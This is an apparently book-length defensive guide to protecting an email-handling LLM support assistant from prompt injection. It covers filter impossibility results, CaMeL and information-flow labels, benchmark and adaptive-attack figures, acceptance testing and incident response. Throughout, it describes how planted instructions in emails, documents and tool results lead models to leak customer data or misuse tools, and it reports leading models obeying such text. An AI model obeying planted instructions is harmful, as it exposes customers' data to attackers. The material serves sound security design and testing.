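Better training data and better thresholds will improve a filter, but there is a mathematical limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no efficient prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long, fixed series of steps to solve, even with many computers. One example is to calculate

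r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square a number t times, one after another.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
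2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between possible words. The attacker uses the digits in place of those random choices, and the program produces an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

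The theorem establishes that such models exist, and the one in the proof is built to search its prompts for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked contrived have led to real thefts. The proof doesn't show that the support assistant's model behaves this way, or indicate how many everyday attacks a filter will miss. A filter could catch 95 percent of the attacks people actually send and still be incomplete in the theorem's sense. The result also applies to filters that are much weaker than the model and can't see its internal workings, so it doesn't rule out a probe that reads the model's activations.

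It does mean a vendor can't honestly promise a small external filter that stops every harmful prompt for any model. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, in cases where harm is hard to recognise. But they note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The stranger's email is such a case for software that has the order record.

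## Limit what a manipulated model can do

Some attacks will get past the detectors. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test, the Gray Swan IPI Arena, in which all 13 leading models sometimes followed planted instructions. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent across 272,000 attacks. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who sent the support assistant 200 emails could expect one to work. The company should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and limit what the surrounding software does with it.

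### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler could write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

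Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had some permissions from Tymshare and others from the user, and no way to specify which the operating system should apply. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

The support assistant's database account can read every customer's record. The equivalent of a capability here is a search tool that the application restricts to one customer before the model runs. A manipulated model could then search for any order number, but the tool would return only that customer's orders.

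Such a tool follows David C's advice to give a model only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If the prompt contains text from several parties, the model should have only the privileges they all share. The application also has to know who wrote the text. An attacker may be able to forge an email's sender, so the application should send order details only to the address on the customer's account.

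### Controls that don't rely on the model

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that untrusted text never directly authorise an outside action. The text can supply evidence or a draft, but ordinary software should check whether the action is within scope.

The simplest way to limit what a manipulated model can do is to give it fewer and narrower tools. The support assistant's email tool accepts any address, so a manipulated model can write to anyone. If the tool accepted only a message and took the address from the customer's account, the model couldn't choose the recipient.

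Microsoft describes a similar agent that processes everything sent to an invoice mailbox. It records the payment details, sends a confirmation and can search a finance document. An attacker sends an invoice containing instructions to search for sensitive information and email back the results. Defender examines the planned search and blocks it, but relies partly on evaluating the action's intent, which it could misjudge. The company using the agent could instead remove the search tool from the invoice workflow and give it to a separate agent that answers employees' questions.

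Software should also check the arguments of each tool call, for example that an order number belongs to the sender and that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid. Other programs shouldn't run the model's text as code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed its model's reply straight to a template engine, a program that builds web pages and can execute instructions in the text. An attacker who controlled the reply could run commands on the server.

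Coding agents need broader tools, so the company has to run them in a sandbox, which limits the files they can access, and add an egress control, which limits where they can send data. But *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed lists are often too loose or too strict. Fetching a public web page is usually harmless, but the request can leak a secret if the address contains one, and the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved domain. Sandboxes also take a lot of upkeep, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

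### When people approve everything

A person can stop a harmful action that no rule covers, but only by reading the request carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

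Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But other studies also found problems with user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that it contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were short of time.

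People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting users vouch for text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted instead of approving ten tool calls. This reduces interruptions but makes a careless approval more dangerous.

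Staff at the example company can't approve every reply, because checking 100,000 replies a day at ten seconds each would take almost 280 hours. The company should reserve approval for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as large refunds. Its own software should show the approver the amount, order and recipient, because an attacker may be able to influence an explanation written by the model.

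### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes most of these decisions in software. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and another that reads untrusted text. Suppose a support manager asks an internal assistant to summarise the latest complaint about order 482913 and send the summary to Priya in the warehouse. The planning model writes a short program:

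```
email = find_latest_email(order="482913")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the complaint", email)
send_email(to="priya@example.com", body=summary)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The planner writes the program from the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never reads the customer's email, so instructions in the email can't change the program.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the first line. It stores the email with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
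3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. If the email says to forward the customer list, this model can at most write something misleading in the summary. The interpreter gives the summary the same tag as the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. Priya's address came from the manager's request, and she is allowed to read complaints, so the interpreter sends the summary.

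If the manager had asked to send the summary to an address given in the complaint, the address would have a tag showing that it came from an outsider. The interpreter could then block the call or ask the manager to confirm the address.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between protecting control flow and protecting data flow. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner protects the control flow, meaning which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. It doesn't protect the data flow, meaning the values that pass between those steps, so CaMeL also needs its tags and policies.

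### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, with text planted to redirect them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o. With no attack, CaMeL completed 53.6 percent of tasks, compared with 83.0 percent for an undefended agent. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, while 57.7 percent succeeded against the undefended agent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results.

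*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Progent, which restricts tool calls with permission rules, completed 59 and let 24 attacks through. The adapter may account for some of the tasks CaMeL failed to complete, but in both sets of results the defense greatly reduced the number of tasks completed.

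CaMeL also uses more tokens than ordinary tool calling. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. At those ratios, an assistant that costs $400 a day would cost about $1,100.

Better documentation can recover some of the lost tasks. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that this worked reasonably well only after the researchers added the output format to every tool's description. But documentation doesn't help with a task like "do whatever this email asks", because the planner can't write the steps in advance.

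The zero successful attacks in the AgentDojo results are weaker evidence for CaMeL than they seem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero by having a language model remove suspicious instructions from tool results, and their system still completed 74 percent of harmless tasks. They conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it, because no wording in an email can add a step to a program that the planner has already written, whereas a stronger attack could deceive the cleaning model.

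### Six patterns and what they give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. CaMeL is an example of one of these designs, the code-then-execute pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | What the agent loses |
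|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | In a user's message, select the wrong action | Requests the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what those calls contain, such as an email's wording | New steps based on what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | Tasks that don't divide neatly by document |
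| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planner handles its answers as variables it can't open | Falsify those answers | Planning that depends on the text |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program before any outside data arrives | Falsify values in the program | Tasks whose steps it can't anticipate |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | Influence the query | Replies that respond to the message's details |

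The patterns suit different applications. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend planning in advance for an assistant that handles an employee's email, because outsiders' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. For a customer-service chatbot, they suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns, because the user may be the attacker.

CaMeL's planner has to start from a trusted request, but the support assistant gets its requests from strangers. If the planner started from the malicious email, the attacker would effectively write the plan. The company's developers therefore have to write the plan in advance.

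### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label says whether data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. If software derives z from x and y, the permitted readers of z are

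R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

that is, the people who may read both x and y.

Suppose the stranger emails to ask for the delivery details of Mrs Okafor's order. The stranger and the support staff may read the email, while Mrs Okafor and the support staff may read her order. Only the support staff may read a reply based on both, so the software won't send it to the stranger. If Mrs Okafor emails about her own order, she may read both the email and the order, so the software sends her the reply. The software doesn't have to decide whether either email is an attack.

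Kolluri and colleagues explain that an action such as deleting a file is allowed only if the decision to take it was influenced by trusted data alone. A tool that sends data out must either meet that condition or send the data only to recipients who are permitted to read it.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted tool results in variables, and the planner can have a quarantined model extract a value from them in a fixed format. The planner can also read the whole text, but doing so makes its context untrusted and restricts its later actions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Practical attacks worked again when the policy checks were turned off, so hiding the text wasn't enough on its own.

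Kolluri and colleagues note that agents with such guarantees complete up to 30 percent fewer AgentDojo tasks, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because an undefended agent would need a person's approval before every consequential action to be comparably safe. With no approvals allowed, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1 percent. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1 percent by giving the planner information about the labels and policies. Comparing agents without approvals seems fairer for a company that would otherwise rely on them, since Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command.

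Kim and colleagues extended the labels to command-line tools. Their system, Flowsh, runs each command in a sandbox, records which files and websites it reads, and updates its label accordingly. A proxy checks each network request before it leaves. Flowsh holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command has finished, so the user can reject them if they break a policy.

This can distinguish the two cases that EDR couldn't tell apart on the developer's laptop. If the agent has read the poisoned documentation page and then runs a command to send the .env file to an outside address, untrusted text has influenced the action and the recipient isn't a permitted reader, so Flowsh blocks the request unless the developer approves it. If she asked for the upload herself and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the policy can allow it.

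Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, it cut approvals by a factor of 22.5, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded.

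Labels are harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because a web page mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents and kept up to 57 percent of leading models' performance. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system that hides everything on the screen that its rules don't identify as trusted. The agent can use a hidden value only after verifying it against a trusted source, such as the user's contact book for an email address.

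No attack in one test set succeeded against either system. Depending on the model, the adapted version of CaMeL completed 18.5 or 27.7 percent of the legitimate tasks, and the newer system completed 86.2 or 81.5 percent. On ordinary tasks with no attack, however, the newer system completed only 31 to 39 percent, compared with 58 percent for an unprotected agent.

### The support assistant, rebuilt

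The support assistant can use a much simpler design, because most customers ask for a few common things. The developers write the program themselves, and a model only sorts the email:

1. The application looks up the sender's address and loads only that customer's orders. If it doesn't recognise the address, it loads none.
2. A model with no tools and no access to customer records reads the email. It fills in a form with a request type from a fixed list, an order number and a two-sentence summary.
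3. The application checks the form. If the customer wants an order's status and the order is theirs, it inserts the status into a prepared message and sends it to the address on the account. For common questions, it sends an approved answer to the same address.
4. The application passes everything else to an employee, along with the original email. It displays the summary as plain text, without links or images. Customers who want to change an order have to log in to the website.

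The stranger's email now reaches an employee. Even an attacker who fully controls the model gains nothing by having it name Mrs Okafor's order on the form, because the order doesn't belong to the sender. The model also can't redirect a reply, because the form has no recipient field.

The attacker can still distort the summary, for example by adding a claim that the sender has already proved their identity. An employee who believed this would become the confused deputy. The employee's software should therefore make the same ownership check, and the company shouldn't pass the summary to another model that has tools. An attacker who forges Mrs Okafor's address could also make the system send her an unwanted status message, but the attacker wouldn't receive it. A daily limit on these messages would keep them from becoming a nuisance.

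The assistant loses some useful functions:

| Customer's request | Original assistant | Rebuilt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | Writes a reply | Sends a prepared message |
| What are your opening hours? | Writes a reply | Sends an approved answer |
| An unusual question | Writes a reply | Passes it to an employee |
| Send my order details to my sister | Sends them | Asks the customer to log in |
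| Several requests that depend on each other | Plans the steps | Passes them to an employee |
| Find my order, which I placed from another address | Searches every customer's records | Passes it to an employee |

The extra work for staff depends on how many emails fit the fixed list. Each additional 1 percent that goes to staff adds 1,000 emails a day, or 50 hours of work at three minutes each. Before rebuilding anything, the company should sort a sample of last month's email and count how many would need an employee. A model could draft some of those replies if it sees only the sender's own records and can't send anything. Employees would still have to read the drafts carefully, which may be hard to keep up.

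### What these designs leave open

A design that stops an email from choosing the agent's actions can still give a user false information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says the quarantined model "can only make an answer wrong", but the plan then uses that answer. Priya could receive a summary that blames the wrong courier, and the labels would show only that the summary came from a customer's email.

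A false answer can also change what the program does. Suppose a plan sends urgent complaints to a director and files the rest. The director's address comes from a trusted source, but whether a complaint goes there depends on the customer's email. To catch this, the interpreter has to track what influenced each choice as well as where each value came from. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that disguise planted text as trusted data. The attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0 percent against CaMeL without policies and 23.1 percent with its normal policies. With strict policies that also tracked influence on choices, none succeeded.

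Writing policies that block attacks without blocking legitimate work is harder outside a benchmark. Hardy had the same trouble with file permissions, where each new permission opened a security hole and each new restriction broke a legitimate program. His last written version of the rules for opening a file needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. A company with many tools has to write rules for each one and revise them whenever a tool changes.

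Even a correct policy may permit a harmful action, because the attacker may need the same kind of action as the user. For example, an agent allowed to pay invoices can pay a fraudulent one. A list of suppliers' verified bank accounts would stop a payment to a new account, and a spending limit would reduce the loss, but neither would detect a real supplier who overcharges.

The hardest tasks are those where untrusted text has to determine what the agent does next. *Trident* (2026) considers an agent that must carry out requests in an email, which determine which tools it calls and how often. The agent can't do the task if it ignores the email, but following it freely gives an attacker control. Labelling every later action as untrusted soon brings the work to a halt, a problem known as label creep.

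*Trident* proposes restricting and measuring how much the text can influence the plan. Seip and colleagues argue that even one bit, a yes or a no, can steer an agent into a harmful branch. Their own method needs an independent source to check against, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, if a user asks an agent to find and buy a laptop in a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence of its condition.

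## Test the layer and run it in service

Suppose a vendor offers the example company a detector that blocked 99 percent of the attacks in a public collection. That score mostly measures how well the detector recognises published attacks. The vendor may have trained the detector on the same collection, and whoever wrote the attacks was trying to beat an earlier system. A real attacker can notice that one email failed and send a different one. Adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defence they face, often beat defences that do very well on fixed collections.

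The collections are also lopsided. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged 20 of them into a set of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and sorted thousands of these by how the text is constructed. Widely used agent benchmarks covered only some of these types of construction, and they rarely include the methods that people favoured when competing to beat a defence.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

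In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
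| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate filter | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a classifier | 71% |
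| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign. PIGuard, which held up best, is Li and Liu's InjecGuard under a new name.

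Most of these results came from software that proposed a text, scored the system's response and revised the text. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the competitors beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that both the software and the competitors attempted, the software succeeded 69 percent of the time and the competitors collectively succeeded 100 percent of the time.

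The percentages look worse than the rates in some other tests because they mostly count scenarios where an attack eventually worked, often after many tries. They don't mean that 90 percent of hostile emails would get past Model Armor. The attackers also had information that a stranger writing to the support assistant lacks. The software received each detector's confidence score after every try, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The company should therefore keep detector scores out of its replies and error messages.

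The Spotlighting result seems to apply only to the version with delimiters, which Hines and colleagues advise against using alone. All 12 defences try either to make the model resist attacks or to recognise them. None is an ordinary permission check, so the results aren't evidence against the check that a customer owns an order.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that small, fixed tests can mislead, and that automated attacks are useful but can't yet replace skilled people. They point out that a test can show only that determined attempts to break a defence failed, not that the defence is robust. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem in their tests, but they still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

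### Results from 2026

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 215 scenarios involving services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. An attacking model wrote a new injection for each run and had up to five tries. Without a guard, the attack success rate ranged from 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The rates include partial successes, and they are high partly because the researchers kept only scenarios that had already worked at least partially on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

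In the same study, letting the attacker retry added 13.6 percentage points to the success rate. Letting it adapt to feedback added another 8.3 points, but with only 96 cases the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4 to +21, so adapting may not have helped. This result doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers had far more computing power and tries.

Dingeto and Leeney's guard, a small classifier that reads tool results, cut attack success on three models from about 87 percent to 11 percent. However, both researchers work for StackOne, which built the guard, and they reran the same attack texts with the guard switched on, so the attacker had no chance to revise them. The guard's detection rate also fell from 99 percent to between 85 and 90 percent on attacks written by models whose output was not in its training data.

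*FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on the most advanced models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon from October 2026. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark with a successful attack on that model. If so, a buyer who relied on other benchmarks would have seen only perfect scores for Carbon and thought it immune.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a study that used an adaptive method on 14 models and isolated individual variables. Isolating variables is good practice for a company too. If it installs a detector in the same week that its provider updates the model, it can't tell which change reduced the number of successful attacks.

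### How much a clean result is worth

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector stops 95 percent of attacks, an attacker who sends 20 malicious emails has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through.

The same formula shows what a test can rule out. Suppose the company runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.) An attacker who made 300 tries at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once.

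| Attacks in the test, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 20 real tries at that rate | Chance in 300 real tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 26% |

Real tries aren't independent, though. If 5 percent of wordings always work and the rest never do, sending the same email 20 times leaves the chance of success at 5 percent. But an attacker who notices which version came closest will do better on the twentieth try than on the first. Once a version works, the attacker can reuse it. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions in two public competitions succeeded, but a single success against the support assistant could expose a customer's address.

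If a vendor makes 300 attacks by rewording 30 originals, and the versions of each original tend to fail together, the test gives closer to 30 independent trials than 300. Even if the layer blocks all 300, it could plausibly miss nearly 10 percent of similar attacks. That estimate doesn't cover kinds of attack that weren't in the test.

### An acceptance test for the support assistant

The company should test the complete application in its final configuration, using a copy with invented customers. It should also write down the pass marks first, because a team with a launch date will find reasons to accept whatever result it gets. These pass marks are examples that suit the company's volume of email:

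| Part of the test | What the company runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Attack families | 600 fixed attacks from many unrelated originals, then two weeks of adaptive attacks | No other customer's data leaves and no forbidden tool call runs |
| Harmless traffic | All email from seven past days | At most 20 alerts a day |
| Completed tasks | 500 ordinary tasks with the layer on and off, and 200 with an attack planted | The layer costs no more than 10 of the 500 tasks |
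| Latency under load | Twice the traffic of the busiest hour | Chat replies start no more than half a second later |
| Detector failure | Each detector stopped, slowed down and returning nonsense | Risky tools switch off, email waits in a queue and staff get an alert |

**Attack families.** The tests should vary how the attack is written, where it enters and what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis's six classes are a useful guide to how attacks are written. They cover the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason given for complying, the imagined situation and the form of the reply. Text can enter the assistant through an email, the chat window, a delivery note or a retrieved document. The attacker might want to get another customer's data, have a message sent to the wrong person, alter content or put a harmful link in a reply. The six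 classes, four entry points and four goals make 96 combinations before the company adds jailbreaks, bulk querying and attempts to extract memorised emails.

Each invented customer should have an address that appears nowhere else, so that software can search outgoing messages for it. But a match doesn't always mean the attack succeeded. Eric, a contributor to the Taiwanese site iThome, ran ten scenarios five times each, and in one run the model refused to obey the attack but quoted its marker text, which an automatic count would have recorded as a success. A language-model judge can also make mistakes, so a person should read every apparent success and a sample of the failures.

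For the adaptive stage, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to AI. The company should tell them exactly which defences it uses, because a defence that depends on secrecy won't work for long. Telling them makes the test harder than most real attacks.

The company should also run a test without the model. A tester writes the model's output by hand, such as a form that names Mrs Okafor's order in reply to a stranger's email, and the surrounding software should refuse it. This test follows from David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use every tool directly. It needs far fewer trials because an ownership check gives the same result however the attacker worded the email. If the check fails this test, the detectors' results hardly matter.

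**Harmless traffic.** Running the detectors on old email takes little staff time, because staff read only the emails that the detectors flag. The limit of 20 alerts a day is based on the staff time worked out earlier. The seven days should include a sale or a postal strike, when customers write angrier and stranger emails than usual.

An assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect security score, so Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark can require both that the attack fails and that the user's legitimate task succeeds. Suppose that in the 200 tasks with planted attacks, 6 attacks work, and the assistant completes the customer's task in 150 of the other 194 cases. A vendor could report that it stopped 97 percent of the attacks, but the assistant resisted the attack and completed the task in only 75 percent of cases.

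**Latency under load.** A detector that is quick with one message can be very slow when many arrive at once. Dingeto and Leeney report a median of 39 milliseconds per text on one processor core, which allows about 25 texts a second. If a fifth of the company's 100,000 emails arrive in the busiest hour, the rate is about 5.6 emails a second, or about 11 at twice that traffic. With three texts to check for each email, the detector then receives 33 texts a second and falls behind by nearly 8 every second. After ten minutes, about 4,600 texts are waiting, and a new one waits three minutes. Processing texts in batches roughly doubles the detector's capacity, which would be enough. The company should compare medians as well as 95th percentiles, for the reason given earlier.

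**Detector failure.** The tester should both stop a detector and slow it down, because many systems handle a crash correctly but let requests through after a timeout. Once the detector recovers, it should check the queued emails before the assistant answers them.

The company should repeat the fixed attacks and the ordinary tasks after every change to the model, the system prompt, the tools or the detectors. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. A provider can update a rented model on its own schedule, so the company should pin a version where the provider allows it.

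### Questions for a vendor

A few questions will expose most weak claims:

- Did the attackers see how the product responded and revise their attacks? If they didn't, the result is a score on a fixed set.
- How many attacks did the test include, and how many unrelated originals did they come from? "No successful attacks" could mean none out of 30.
- What was the false-positive rate at the same threshold, and on how many harmless texts? A vendor can quote its best detection rate at one setting and its best false-positive rate at another.
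- How many legitimate tasks did the protected application complete?
- Which model, product version and settings did the test use, and when?
- Which messages does the product never receive?
- What does the product do when it times out?
- Who designed the test and who paid for it?
- May the customer attack the product and publish the results?

To its credit, Dingeto and Leeney's paper answers most of these questions, and the answers make its headline figures less impressive. It reports a false-positive rate of 0.0 percent on realistic harmless text, but it tested only 110 tool results and acknowledges that the true rate could be as high as 2.7 percent. At that rate, if the support assistant read 100,000 tool results a day, there would be 2,700 false alarms a day.

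A detector can also perform very differently from one test to another. PromptGuard 2 detected none of the attacks from AgentRedBench. ProtectAI's detector found 9.8 percent of them and wrongly flagged 13.6 percent of the harmless texts. Neither was trained on tool results, so buyers could learn very little from a good score on chat messages about how well these detectors would catch attacks in tool results.

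### From audit mode to blocking

A detector that passes the acceptance test should still start in audit mode. The test covers past email, but customers will write about new products, and the company may have misjudged how many alerts its staff can handle. Two to four weeks is a reasonable initial period. Somebody should set the end date and the conditions for blocking in advance, or the detector may stay in audit mode for years.

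The ownership check, the limit on recipients and the egress control should block from the first day instead of starting in audit mode, because their rules are exact and a miss does serious damage. If one of them blocks a legitimate request, its rule is wrong and the developers can fix it.

The company should switch detectors to blocking mode one at a time, starting with a small share of traffic, and keep watching the alert rate afterwards. A sudden rise may come from an attack or from customers quoting a new marketing email. A sudden fall may mean the detector has stopped receiving text.

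### What to record

An investigator has to be able to reconstruct what the model read, what it asked for and why the software allowed it. Each request needs an identifier that links these records:

| Record | What it contains | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, with the source of each part | Which email or document carried the attack |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments, its result and any refusal | What the attacker reached |
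| Decisions | Each detector's score, the threshold and the action taken | Which control failed |
| Versions | The model, system prompt, tools, detectors and rules | Whether a recent change opened the gap |
| Identity | The sender or account, and whose data the tool returned | Who lost data, and to whom |

Versions are the easiest to forget. If an attack worked on Sunday and the developers changed the system prompt on Monday, replaying the attack on Tuesday may give a harmless result only because the prompt is different. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts.

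David C recommends using failed tool calls as an early warning, but to do that the company has to separate attackers from customers who make mistakes. Suppose 300 of the day's 100,000 emails name an order that doesn't belong to the sender. Most come from typing errors or customers with two email addresses, so alerting on each one would give the staff more alerts than they could handle. A sender who is refused access to five different orders in a day is much more unusual, and so are 20 new senders who ask about the same order. The company can find the 20 senders only if it compares refusals across accounts.

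The logs hold customers' letters, addresses and perhaps passwords that somebody pasted into a chat. An intruder who can't get into the customer database may find much of the same data in the logs. The company should mask card numbers and access keys before storing a record, keep the full text for a short period, such as 30 days, and keep the rest of the record for longer. Few employees should have access, and the system should record each time one of them opens a conversation. The application's account should be able to add records but not alter or delete them.

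The logs also contain the attackers' text, which can still work as an injection. If an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise a day's alerts, that assistant reads every attack in them. It should have no tools that can send data out or change a system, and the log viewer should display everything as plain text.

### An incident from alert to retest

Suppose customers can sign in to the chat window and ask about their orders. The developers then add a tool that searches for parcels by street, so customers can find misdelivered ones.

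1. **Alert, 9:12.** The system reports that one account has had 14 order lookups refused in 20 minutes. The injection detector has scored every message as harmless.
2. **Investigation, 9:20.** An analyst opens the session. After the refusals, the model called the new parcel search three times, and it returned other customers' parcels. Two replies gave a surname and a house number. The output check missed them because it looks for complete postal addresses.
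3. **Containment, 9:26.** The analyst switches off the parcel search for everyone and suspends the account. Suspending the account alone wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could open another. The chat window continues to answer other questions. The company saves the session and all the version records before anybody changes the code.
4. **Scope, 11:00.** Software goes through every parcel search since Thursday and compares the owner of each parcel with the account that asked. It finds 61 searches that returned somebody else's parcel. Most came from honest customers looking for a missing delivery, but they received private data too, so the company has to count those disclosures as well.
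5. **Repair, the same afternoon.** The developers change the tool so that it can confirm only whether a courier has reported the customer's own parcel as misdelivered. They don't add the attacker's phrases to a blocklist, since the phrases weren't the cause.
6. **Retest, the next day.** A tester calls the tool directly with other customers' streets, then replays the recorded session and tries new approaches. The company reruns the ordinary tasks to make sure that honest customers can still get help. It adds the attack to its fixed set and reopens the tool for 5 percent of sessions first.

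Replaying the recorded session 50 times would add little to the retest, because all 50 runs test the same conversation. Direct calls to the tool are better evidence. No access key appears in any logged prompt, so the company doesn't need to replace its keys. Its lawyers have to decide whom to notify, and they can find the list of affected customers in the records from the fourth step.

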